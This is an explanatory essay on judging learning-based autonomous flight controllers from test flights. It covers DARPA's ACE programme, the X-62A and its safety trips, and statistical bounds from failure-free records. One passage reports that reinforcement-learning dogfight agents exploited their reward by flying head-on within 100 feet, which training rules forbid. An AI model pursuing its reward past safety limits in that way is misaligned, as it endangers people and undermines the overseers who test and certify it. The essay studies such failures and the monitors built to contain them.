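# Trusting learning-based autonomous systems with safety-critical control on the evidence of test flights and demonstrations

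## What is being decided, and what counts as evidence

A learning-based autonomous system acts without continuous human control, and its behaviour comes from training on data or simulated trials rather than from rules that engineers wrote by hand. Engineers have built such systems to fly aircraft, to keep aircraft from colliding and to drive cars on public roads. Control in these uses is safety-critical because an error can kill people. Before the system goes into service, someone with the authority to do so must decide whether it may act with no person ready to correct it.

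That person may be a regulator, a procurement official or a government minister. Their most vivid evidence is often a record of test flights or test drives, perhaps including one they rode along on, as the US Air Force secretary did in May 2024 in an F-16 flown by a trained program. How much such a record shows depends on exactly what was tested, who arranged the test, and which situations the test was unlikely to include.

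The decision is mostly about what role the human keeps. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, use the standard terms. With a human in the loop, the machine takes no action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and gives guidance. With the human out of the loop, it acts alone, perhaps after some initial instructions. Having a human on the loop is a safeguard only if that person has the time and information to intervene. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives missile defence as a case where the operator may not exercise judgement, either because there are too few seconds to respond or because the operator blindly trusts the system or refuses to trust it at all.

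Who decides depends on the machine. For an American weapon that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must give approval before formal development starts, and a similar panel must approve it again before it goes to the forces. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides for civil aircraft in the United States, and the designer must provide the proof.

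### Reinforcement learning, and three meanings of "still learning"

Many of these controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. At each moment, the program being trained, called the agent, receives an observation (such as the aircraft's position and speed) and returns an action, such as a movement of the controls. A reward function gives the result a numerical score. Over many simulated runs, the training procedure adjusts the agent's internal parameters to raise the total reward of a run. This total is typically a sum of the form r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Hobbs and Li match these terms to those of control engineering. The agent corresponds to the controller, its policy (the rule that leads from observations to actions) to the control law, and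 the reward to the cost function that a control engineer tries to minimise.

The resemblance ends when someone asks why the controller does what it does. Conventional aviation safety methods assume that a designer can explain every aspect of a design, and the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* treats this as the central difficulty. In reinforcement learning, engineers write the reward and training produces the behaviour, usually as a neural network with thousands of numerical weights or more. If the reward leaves out something that matters, such as wear on the airframe, training does not push the agent to account for it.

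People often describe a learning-based agent as "still learning", which can mean any of three arrangements. The value of a flight record as evidence depends on which one applies.

A *frozen model* does not change while it is in use. Twenty flights are therefore twenty observations of the same program, and their results can be combined as evidence, at least for conditions like those of the flights. The FAA calls this "learned" AI and thinks a developer can carry out the safety assurance during design and validation, before the system enters service.

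When engineers retrain a model between flights, each flight still uses a frozen model, but afterwards they train it again on the new data and load a new version. The FAA would put every new version through safety assurance, and accepts that this limits how often a developer can update. This is justified because training involves chance. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) warns that several training runs on the same inputs may produce different models. Twenty flights spread over five versions are therefore five short records, and someone has to show by testing that what held for the second version holds for the fifth. For this reason, the manual requires operational testers to record when, how and how often developers train the models, including during the test itself.

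*A controller that adapts in flight* changes its parameters while the aircraft is in the air. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes test results for such a system as only a "snapshot" of its performance. In its example, a ground vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces, a change that nobody may notice until the vehicle has to cross brown terrain. A more worrying possibility, also from the guidebook, is that a system operating mostly in ordinary situations loses what it had learned about rare but important ones. The FAA believes that nobody can qualify each version of such a controller, because there is a new version every moment, so the safety argument has to address the learning process itself. The agency regards that as a research topic.

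An official who hears that a system "learns from every flight" should find out which of these is meant before counting the flights. The middle case is the easiest to misread, because the thing under test changes while the aircraft, the program's name and perhaps the test pilot stay the same.

### Demonstrations, tests and certification

A demonstration shows that a system can do a task under chosen conditions. Even a difficult and honest demonstration can provide an official with little evidence about how the system will perform under other conditions. Tests and certification differ from demonstrations mainly in that people who want the system to succeed have less control over the arrangements.

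| | Who chooses the conditions | Who sets the pass criteria | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The developer or sponsor | Often nobody in advance; otherwise the developer or sponsor | The sponsor and the invited audience |
| Developmental test | The contractor's and the government's test teams | The programme, in its requirements and specifications | The test teams, who report to the programme and its overseers |
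| Operational test | An operational test agency, with scenarios drawn from the planned use | The programme's requirements and a test strategy set down beforehand | The test agency and, for systems on an oversight list, an independent director |
| Certification | The applicant, who must cover the whole range of intended use | The regulator, in its rules | The regulator |

The military rows follow American practice. A developmental test compares a system with its specification, mainly to find faults while engineers can still fix them cheaply. For an operational test, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) requires a system that represents what the forces will receive, trained operators, and realistic conditions, including relevant extremes of the environment and the full range of expected threats. Even here, the roles are not fully separate, because the programme manager,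 who has an interest in the result, helps to derive the scenarios. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation provides a check by reporting independently on the systems on the oversight list.

The instruction allows operational testers to count data from earlier developmental tests, which saves flights. They must first score the data for suitability, and they must review accepted data in case later hardware or software changes have affected it. If engineers retrain a program every few weeks, that review could disqualify much of its earlier test data.

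Regulators decide whether to certify a system by judging a whole body of evidence, of which flights are one part. The FAA's rules require the designer to show that a system performs its intended function and that the effects of any failure stay within acceptable limits. The designer cannot pass that duty to the software or to the tools that produced it.

The military rules also have a gap. The department's December 2024 manual on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems excluded reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. The general instruction still applied to programmes that used reinforcement learning, but the detailed procedures focused on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. A controller trained by trial and error does not fit that pattern well, because there is no list of correct answers for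 a dogfight.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Hobbs and Li define trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability in situations of uncertainty. That willingness is a state of a person, and trustworthiness is the extent to which the system deserves it. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) ties trustworthiness to objective assessment against appropriate standards and leaves the user's feelings for separate study.

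People can trust a system more or less than it deserves. Since 2014, the F-16 has carried an automatic system that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. It has no learned component, and by 2023 it was credited with saving 13 pilots. Yet in a study of pilots' trust in an automatic system of this kind, cited by Hobbs and Li, one pilot said that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Pilots could therefore stop trusting a system that was still trustworthy, since one mistake might matter little in its overall record. Hobbs and Li also say that people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, and so start out trusting it more than the evidence supports.

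Trust and trustworthiness both matter to a decision, since a safe system protects nobody if its operators switch it off. But they need different evidence. A smooth flight may greatly change a passenger's trust, but the aircraft is as trustworthy on landing as it was on take-off, unless it adapts in flight. The flight has only added one observation, in chosen conditions, to what is known about the aircraft. The FAA goes further and avoids speaking of trust in AI altogether, because it is concerned that talking about software as a colleague makes it less clear that the designer is responsible for what the software does.

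### The kinds of evidence

An official may hold any of five kinds of evidence, and each can reveal something that the others show poorly or not at all.

- Simulation can reveal how the agent behaves in a very large number of situations, including some that are too infrequent or too dangerous to fly.
- Flights with a safety pilot, a person on board who watches the agent and can take over, can reveal whether the agent works with real sensors in real air, and how often the person saw a need to step in.
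- Unsupervised operation can reveal what follows from the agent's errors when nobody corrects them.
- Analysis of the design can reveal which failures would be dangerous and whether the rest of the aircraft would contain them.
- Mathematical proof can reveal whether a stated property holds for every case that the mathematical model covers.

Each kind of evidence also has a specific weakness. If engineers train and test an agent in the same simulator, the test won't reveal the simulator's errors. Under the Department of Defense's manual, testers guard against a related problem by keeping an independent set of test data that the developers never see. A safety pilot cuts short the most informative moments of a flight, because after a takeover nobody can be sure whether the agent would have recovered. Unsupervised operation avoids both simulator errors and pilot takeovers, but it exposes people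 to the risk that the official is trying to measure.

Design analysis is hard to apply to neural networks. Engineers normally trace each low-level requirement up to a higher one and show that nothing is missing. The FAA says that these links are broken in a learned component, and that engineers may be unable even to identify how it could misbehave. Proof gives better coverage because it can deal with cases that no tester would think to try. However, it takes a lot of resources for large systems and is poorly suited to some aspects of autonomy, especially complicated interaction with the physical world. It is often more practical to prove something about a small separate monitor that overrides the agent, an arrangement called runtime assurance.

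Since no single kind of evidence is enough, Chance and colleagues favour combining different methods, such as formal analysis and testing, and checking that the results agree. That seems right, provided that the methods can fail in different ways. If a simulation and a proof share a wrong assumption about the sensors, their results can agree and both be wrong. Chance and colleagues also doubt that even a good combination of methods before release is enough for systems with very varied surroundings, and they want monitoring to continue once the systems are in service.

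### Operating conditions and rare conditions

Every claim that a system is safe is a claim about a range of situations, stated or not. These operating conditions include weather, terrain, traffic, speed, height, the behaviour of other people and, for a weapon, the behaviour of an enemy. The FAA expects the developer of a frozen model to consider the conditions the model will meet over the product's whole life.

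Ten factors with ten settings each give ten billion combinations, and the Department of Defense's guidebook puts the number of possible conditions and scenarios for an autonomous system in the billions to trillions. No programme flies more than a small fraction of these. The same was true of older aircraft, but if a wing behaved well at two speeds, aerodynamics gave engineers grounds to expect it to behave well in between. A learned component may have no such underlying model, so good results at two test points are weaker evidence of how it will behave between them. Repeating one test many times helps even less, because it measures only how much the result varies at that point.

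The range of uses and conditions also changes after the decision. Designers intended the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb for fixed targets such as buildings, and crews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. An autonomous system may have no crew to make that kind of adjustment. If a surveillance aircraft navigates by satellite, a clean record in a quiet theatre is not evidence that it will work in a war where the enemy jams the signal.

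Rare conditions occur so infrequently in use that a normal test programme will probably not encounter them. If one arises on average once in 10,000 flights, a programme of 100 flights has about a one per cent chance of encountering it, while a fleet that makes 10,000 flights a year will encounter it about once a year on average. Some rare conditions are known in advance, such as the loss of a particular sensor, and testers can stage them, usually in simulation first. Others are combinations of ordinary things that nobody thought to test together, such as a low sun, a wet runway and an unusual vehicle, so no test card exists for them. A test record without failures cannot show that these combinations are harmless. At best it supports an upper confidence bound, a limit on how often failures of any kind could be happening, and only for conditions like those of the test.

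These conditions also matter most for a safety decision, because many failures with grave consequences are very rare. The department's guidebook cites this rarity, and the fact that complete testing before deployment is often impossible, as reasons to keep testing autonomous systems after the forces have accepted them. Later testing can find failures that the earlier programme missed, but only after the official has allowed the system into service.

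## The AI-flown F-16 and the Air Force secretary's flight

In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then the US Air Force secretary, flew in an F-16 controlled by an AI agent, less than four years after a learned agent beat a fighter pilot 5–0 in a simulated contest. The two events are linked by Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a research programme begun in 2019 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative military technology. ACE aimed to automate close-range air combat and to win pilots' trust in the automation, so that a person on board could leave the dogfight to the machine and manage the wider battle.

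The evidence came first from simulation, then from flights against simulated opponents, then from flights against a crewed F-16, and then from a flight with Secretary Kendall on board. Each stage was harder than the last in some respects but no harder in others, so what Kendall's flight could add to the evidence depends on which parts of the task were still easy when he flew.

### A 5–0 win in simulation

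In August 2020 DARPA held the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams' programs fought each other in simulated F-16s at close range with guns only. An agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat the other seven and then won all five fights against an experienced F-16 pilot. The pilot wore a virtual-reality headset and never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. Heron had trained the agent by reinforcement learning on 4 billion simulated dogfights, and the rules did not allow it to keep learning during the contest, according to *AI Versus Ace*.

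The agent won with tactics that the Air Force forbids in training. It turned straight towards its opponent, fired, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. In training, pilots normally have to stay 500 feet apart and may not fly head-on at each other. These rules prevent accidents, and they also make sense in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very short range may fly into the debris. Heron's agent had an excellent record in the simulator, where, according to the Center for Public Integrity, it destroyed rival programs 213 times and was destroyed 16 times.

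The scoring helps to explain this behaviour. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the runner-up, a Lockheed Martin agent that also beat a human pilot 5–0. In the contest simulator, an aircraft scored only by doing damage, which it did by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose, at a distance *d* of 500 to 3,000 feet. The damage per second was (3000 − *d*)/2500, so it rose from zero at 3,000 feet to its maximum at 500 feet.

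Pope and colleagues had to write further rewards themselves, including a penalty for flying too low. Their agent switched between three separately trained policies, two of which specialised in shooting. The reward for those two included no 500-foot rule or any other penalty for getting too close to the other aircraft, and they learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

The simulator also gave each agent the opponent's exact position, speed and attitude, with no sensor noise. Even so, when Pope and colleagues ran the same agent on a different type of graphics processor, its outputs differed by about 0.000001. The agent acted 50 times per simulated second, and the differences compounded, sometimes turning a win into a loss. The team dealt with this by training on values cut to a few decimal places. These reversals show that one run from a given starting position was weak evidence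 about the next run from the same position. They do not show that the agent was dangerous, because small differences can decide an evenly matched fight.

DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) quotes Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed ACE at the time, as saying that the agent had beaten the pilot "in this limited environment", which was a fair description. According to Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*, Bell, of Heron Systems, said that the company could adjust the agent to put more weight on its own safety. Perhaps it could, but the adjusted agent would use different tactics, and the 5–0 score would not measure its performance.

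### From the simulator to the aircraft

ACE skipped a planned phase of flying its agents on smaller aircraft and went straight to a full-size jet, which saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The jet was the X-62A, also known as VISTA, a two-seat F-16 with flight controls that engineers can program to imitate other aircraft. The Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California had used it for more than two decades.

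The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counted 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, shared between ACE and the laboratory's own programme for longer-range combat. All opponents and weapons were simulated. Engineers could swap one team's agent for another's in minutes, and could update an agent with data from a flight and fly it again within hours.

Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who had taken over ACE, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA did not say what the differences were. Shield AI, one of four developers whose agents flew for ACE that December, had bought Heron in 2021. Its *Autonomy for the World* gives a more specific account, though the company is describing its own product. During early flights, the test pilots found that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing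 speed to range, and the engineers built it into the training. The company says precision and safety improved immediately in later tests.

This fault resembles the behaviour seen in 2020, and the checks before flight had not removed it. Shield AI expected an agent to kill its opponent in more than 90 per cent of fights it started with the advantage, and to be killed in fewer than 10 per cent of those it started on the defensive. It also measured how smoothly the agent used the controls. An agent could apparently do well enough on these measures and still fly in a way that troubled an experienced pilot. That is a good argument for flight tests, and Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, made it too when he said "it's all guesswork" until an agent flies.

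Every such correction also produced a new version. ACE flew 21 times between December 2022 and September 2023, in three separate periods. Over those flights the team reprogrammed the agents almost daily and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, as The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports. The number of lines is a poor measure of how much the agents themselves changed, because retraining alters a network's numerical weights, and a great deal of flight-critical code may lie outside the network. Still, nobody could call the result 21 trials of one system. (Even 21 clean flights by a single frozen model would set only a loose limit on its failure rate.)

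In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined speed, they would have covered the distance in a little over one second. These flights were an advance on the simulator because the opponent was a human pilot making their own choices in real flight.

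The passing distance also shows how much the agents differed from the 2020 winner. It was four times the usual 500-foot minimum and twenty times the gap that Heron's agent sometimes left. By then the developers were training and testing agents for compliance with flight limits, collision avoidance, combat training rules and clear lines of fire, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*. The 2023 flights are therefore much better evidence about safety than the 2020 contest. Because the agents had changed, the 2020 score is almost no evidence about how well the 2023 agents fought.

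The flights still simplified air combat in a major way. An Air Force test pilot wrote in *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that VISTA did not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or non-cooperative adversaries. The ACE agents did not have to find an enemy with a radar or infrared camera, tell one aircraft from another, or cope with jamming.

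### How the aircraft contained the agent

The Air Force could fly such new software in a crewed jet because the agent never had sole control of the aircraft. Que Harris, Lockheed Martin's lead flight controls engineer for the X-62A, explained in a DARPA video that the agents send commands as if they were flying the simulated model of the aircraft. Harris called the arrangement a "sandbox for autonomy". It let engineers load and replace agents in a confined part of the flight controls.

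The safety trips around this sandbox monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service that interviewed Gray. When the aircraft approaches one of the limits, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Gray, who flew as a safety pilot for ACE, said that a trip can be disconcerting because for a moment "things still look like they're going bad". The safety pilot can also disconnect the agent at any time.

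Engineers proved the trip system in the late 1990s, and the school did not change it when it installed machine learning in 2022. The War Zone instead describes the trips as part of the agents themselves, which would mean that the safeguard could change every time engineers retrained an agent. Gray's account, which separates the trips from the agents, is probably right. It also fits an AFRL official's statement that the trip system allowed teams to update agents and refly them within hours without airworthiness problems.

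Gray called the agents "completely unproven robots" and in the same interview said that every test had been "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. Both can be true, because a crew can fly an unproven agent at ordinary risk as long as a proven system takes over in time. A safe flight is therefore evidence about the agent and its safeguards together. Crediting the agent alone would require knowing how often the safeguards intervened and how close the agent came to needing them.

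Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* that tripping on a conservative limit may also stop an autonomous system from finishing its task. They tested a gentler alternative on VISTA. Their software repeatedly predicts whether a fixed backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, could still bring the aircraft back without breaking a limit. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup manoeuvre, using a number λ that ranges from 0 (only the pilot's command) to 1 (only the backup manoeuvre).

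In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the software kept the aircraft within its limits on g-force, altitude and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The guarantee depends on a sufficiently accurate model of how the aircraft moves. Singletary and colleagues had a human pilot rather than a learned agent give the commands, so they did not test how a learned agent performs when software partly overrides it.

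### What officials claimed in April 2024

The Air Force and DARPA publicised the dogfights in April 2024, about seven months after they took place. Two statements about safety came out then, and they are easy to confuse.

A speaker in DARPA's video said that in the test campaign "there were no violations of the training rules", which set out the safety and ethical norms for aircrew. According to the Air Force's own article, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), no test pilot had needed the safety switch in the dogfights. The claim about the rules concerns the aircraft's behavior over the campaign, while the one about the switch concerns only the safety pilots' actions in the dogfights, which were one part of the 21 flights.

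Neither statement covers the automatic trips. A trip can disconnect an agent before it breaks any training rule and without the safety pilot touching the switch, so the statements could both be true even if the campaign had thirty trips. The official accounts of the 21 flights do not give the number of trips, or even the number of dogfights.

Shield AI's account is slightly less absolute than DARPA's. It describes "near-zero safety violations" as a top priority and lists two of the criteria for breaking off a fight, a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a separation of at least 1,000 feet. The company may have been stating a goal for its whole test process, including simulation, so this does not contradict DARPA. However, an official would want to know whether the two were counting the same events.

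Officials also declined to publish the agents' win-loss record against the human pilot, citing national security, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Hefron said asking who won does not capture the nuance of the tests. That was reasonable, because the main purpose was to learn how to test learned agents safely in the air, and the military had no way to certify them for flight.

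But the public still heard favourable summaries. In December 2023 Kendall said, after a DARPA briefing on combat between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". Shield AI's president, Brandon Tseng, told The War Zone that his company's fighter agent wins 99.9 per cent of engagements. Neither man said how many fights there were or under what conditions. There may be good reasons to keep such data secret, but without it outsiders should give the summaries very little weight.

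The April 2024 record does show that, with these safeguards and at these distances, learned agents can fly a fighter against a crewed fighter without anyone being hurt. Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant, said that the team had shown "this can be executed safely and responsibly", and on the published evidence he is correct. But his claim is about a way of testing, and trusting an agent in combat is a much larger step.

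### Kendall's flight of 2 May 2024

Kendall sat in the front seat for about an hour, with a safety pilot behind him. Copp (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, that the aircraft flew at more than 550 miles per hour and subjected him to five times the force of gravity. It passed within 1,000 feet of a crewed F-16. The official account, *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* (Hatch and Kozaitis), describes a series of test points, each part of a dogfight, in which the agents responded to a simulated threat. Neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls during the flight.

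Kendall later said that the opponent was a "very good" pilot with 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience and that the contest he saw was roughly even, according to Defense One's *AI-powered F-16 impresses ride-along SECAF in dogfight*. He added that a less experienced pilot would have lost, but no such fight took place.

In Copp's paraphrase, Kendall said after landing that he had seen enough on the flight to let this "still-learning" AI decide whether to fire weapons in war. The AI was still learning in the sense that it was retrained in a simulator between flights, so Kendall rode with one version of the agent. Any agent the Air Force sends to war will be a later version, probably flying a different aircraft.

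Kendall also said that there will always be human oversight when weapons are used. How reassuring that is depends on what the human can do. In December 2023 he had told a defence forum, "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose," DefenseScoop reported. He said people could supervise, but would lose if they tried to intervene. In the terms Hobbs and Li use, this is a human on the loop without enough time to act. Such a person can decide where the aircraft goes and what it may attack, and can answer for the result afterwards, but cannot be relied on to stop a wrong shot.

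The agent's own judgement about weapons would then have to be very good, and the flight provided little evidence about it. Kendall watched two aircraft manoeuvre for a position from which one could launch a missile. Reaching that position takes flying skill, but deciding to launch also requires knowing that the other aircraft is an enemy and that nobody else is in the way. The test team had arranged the only opponent, and the X-62A did not yet have real sensors, so the flight could not test whether the agent would mistake an airliner for a bomber.

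Copp wrote that Kendall had travelled to Edwards to see AI fly and to "make a public statement of confidence in its future role", so the purpose of the flight was settled before take-off. The Air Force was already planning a fleet of more than 1,000 uncrewed aircraft with AI. The flight could not have informed Kendall's decision to go ahead with the programme for these aircraft, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, because he had already made it. He had said that ACE's successes contributed to that decision.

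There is still a reasonable case for it. Although one successful flight is weak evidence for a system, a failure can be strong evidence against it, and the Air Force let reporters from AP and NBC witness this flight. If the safety pilot had needed to take over, Kendall would have found it hard to say he was confident in the system. He also experienced things that briefings convey badly, such as how abrupt the manoeuvres are and how closely the safety pilot has to watch, which will have helped him understand pilots' reports. The X-62A had made about two dozen similar flights since the previous September, and Kendall had been briefed on results that the public has never seen. His confidence may have rested mainly on this other evidence.

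If so, the argument should rest on those results. Kendall could have asked an independent test office to review them and say publicly, without the classified details, whether they supported trusting an agent with weapons. The physical risk he took is weaker evidence than it appears, because Gray rated these tests as no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying, given the trips and the safety pilot. Kendall's flight mainly showed confidence in those safeguards, and an uncrewed combat aircraft will have no safety pilot on board.

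The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned of serious concerns about "ceding life-and-death decisions to sensors and software" and has called for an urgent international response, Copp reported. Some of that concern is about reliability, and more evidence could reduce it. But the concern is also that nobody would have decided on the particular killing, which would be true even if the agent never made a mistake. Kendall conceded some of this at the conference where he described the dogfight. He said that the United States still had to work out how to apply the laws of armed conflict to automated machines, and how to hold accountable the people who create, test and use them.

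### The flights since then

By the summer of 2026, developers had flown agents on other fighters and had begun to remove some of the simplifications of 2023 and 2024. The first important flights took place in Sweden on 28 May and 3 June 2025, when Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, took control of a Saab Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea. Helsing (2025) says it used reinforcement learning through self-play, in which an agent improves by fighting copies of itself. The agent flew beyond-visual-range combat, at distances where pilots cannot see each other, with a safety pilot on board.

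Accounts of the three flights differ. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with 'Centaur'* reports that the first two used a simulator and only the third was against a crewed Gripen D. It also reports that a pilot carried out the agent's commands. Airframer reports that all three flights took place over the Baltic against a second Gripen, and that Centaur took full control. ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025), which carries Saab's statement, supports Airframer's account of who had control. One possible explanation for the differences is that the first two flights used a real aircraft against simulated opponents.

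The Gripen tests went beyond the X-62A's dogfights in one respect, because the aircraft's own sensors identified and tracked the targets, according to Airframer. The team also varied speeds, angles and starting positions in the third flight. It was more cautious about weapons. Centaur only cued the pilot to fire, so a person still made the decision that Kendall said he would trust to an agent. Three flights by the companies that sell the aircraft and the agent are only a demonstration, but the division of work between agent and pilot was clearer than in most of the American accounts.

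Lockheed Martin and the Test Pilot School then tried missile evasion on the X-62A in a project called HAVE REMY, which the company announced in February 2026. Students at the school defined the scenario and flew agents through more than 100 test points. Lockheed Martin claimed "robust sim-to-real transfer", meaning that what the agents had learned in simulation also worked in flight. The Aviationist noted that it was unclear whether the team repeatedly retrained the agents between flights or moved from simulator to aircraft only once. The test points could therefore belong to one agent or to many. Readers also can't calculate the rate of successful evasions from the company's count of tests.

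The students in HAVE REMY gave feedback on monitoring algorithms that compare an agent's behaviour in the air with its behaviour in simulation. If such monitors work, they could show when a flight has gone outside the conditions for which the simulated results are good evidence. That would make billions of simulated missions more useful to whoever has to approve the agent.

The sensor gap began to close in April 2026. In a test programme called HAVE HEAT, the X-62A carried Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, which finds and tracks aircraft by their infrared emissions. An agent used the pod's data to fly 27 intercepts of a real T-38 jet in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). D'Urso (2026) reported in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that the results became public only on 4 August.

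Simulated sensor data had been a legitimate choice until then. Engineers try to isolate one problem at a time, as New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains, and real sensor data is noisy, ambiguous and incomplete. HAVE HEAT showed that an agent could use such data to steer towards a live target, which is the most relevant addition to the record since Kendall's flight. However, the published number covers only completed intercepts, not failed attempts, and nothing in the announcements suggests that the T-38 was trying hard to hide or escape. The agent also did not have to choose between an enemy and a harmless aircraft.

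In the same month, the school ran a second programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, on the X-62A. According to Kohler in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, it included a third-party agent and tested stronger safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its user. The next upgrade will add a radar.

The number of aircraft has also changed. Under a programme called VENOM, the Air Force and DARPA have modified standard F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida so that agents can fly them. Check flights began in June 2026 and an agent took control in the air in July, according to the U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026), summarising a newspaper report, states that six jets have been modified and that a human pilot still handles take-off and can override the agent. According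 to DARPA (2026), the modification does not change the jet's core software, and the pilot uses a switch to change between human and AI control.

Six aircraft could produce far more flight data than one. If the Air Force froze an agent and flew it on all six, it could begin to build a record for a single system, which was impossible on the X-62A because its agents were retrained so quickly. Under the current plan, though, the flights will probably be more varied. The aircraft will serve DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which will test several agents in combat beyond visual range and later with several aircraft at once. Valpiani, who had been commandant of the Test Pilot School when Kendall flew, was a brigadier general managing AIR when DARPA announced the flights. He said then that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat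 AI in the confusion of modern warfare.

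## What a run of flights without failure can prove

Even if a single frozen model had flown all 21 of ACE's flights in similar conditions without a dangerous failure, that record would prove very little about its safety, as a short calculation shows.

### The bound from zero failures

Let *p* be the unknown probability that the agent fails dangerously on any one flight. The chance that one flight goes well is 1 − *p*. If the flights are independent, which means that each has the same chance of failure whatever happened on the others, the chance that *n* flights all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high failure probability makes a long clean record unlikely. The usual method is to find the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening, and to rule out every value above it. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

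*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95 per cent upper confidence bound. For more than a few dozen flights, it is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Flights without failure | Highest failure probability per flight not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 21 | 13.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (one in 100,000) |

The first row applies to Kendall's flight alone. The bound for 21 flights is 13.3 per cent, so an agent that failed on one flight in eight would still have had about a 6 per cent chance of completing all 21 without a failure.

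The 13.3 per cent figure is an upper bound. The agent's true failure rate is probably far lower, but the evidence for that has to come from something other than the count of flights. The bound also depends on what an official counts as a failure. If automatic safety trips counted and one had occurred in the 21 flights, the bound would rise to about 21 per cent.

Suppose an official would accept one dangerous failure in 100,000 flights. Showing that a system meets this limit through test flights alone would take about 300,000 flights without a failure. If each of the six modified F-16s in Florida flew once every day, that would take about 137 years.

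Civil aviation requires much higher reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours for critical systems on airliners. They show that this requirement is reasonable. At that rate, a single critical system still has about a one in ten chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Showing that a system meets the requirement would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying continuously.

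A fighter doesn't have to meet an airliner's safety standard. Littlewood and Strigini point out that military systems often have lower safety requirements, because the sophisticated technology that protects a crew from the enemy also brings more faults. But 21 flights fall short of even the easier target by a factor of about 14,000.

### Conditions that 21 flights would probably miss

The same arithmetic shows how a serious fault can stay hidden. Suppose a dangerous condition arises in one flight in 200, and the agent fails every time. The chance that 21 test flights never meet the condition, and so never reveal the fault, is 0.995²¹, or about 90 per cent. A test team would need about 600 flights for a 95 per cent chance of meeting the condition at least once. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying once a week, would meet it about 260 times a year.

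If the agent meets a condition once and copes, that single success is also weak evidence that it will cope again, as the first row of the table shows.

The risk may also be spread across many rare conditions. One hundred conditions that each arise once in 20,000 flights carry the same total risk as one condition that arises once in 200, but finding and fixing one of the hundred removes only 1 per cent of that risk. Ordinary software seems to behave this way. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

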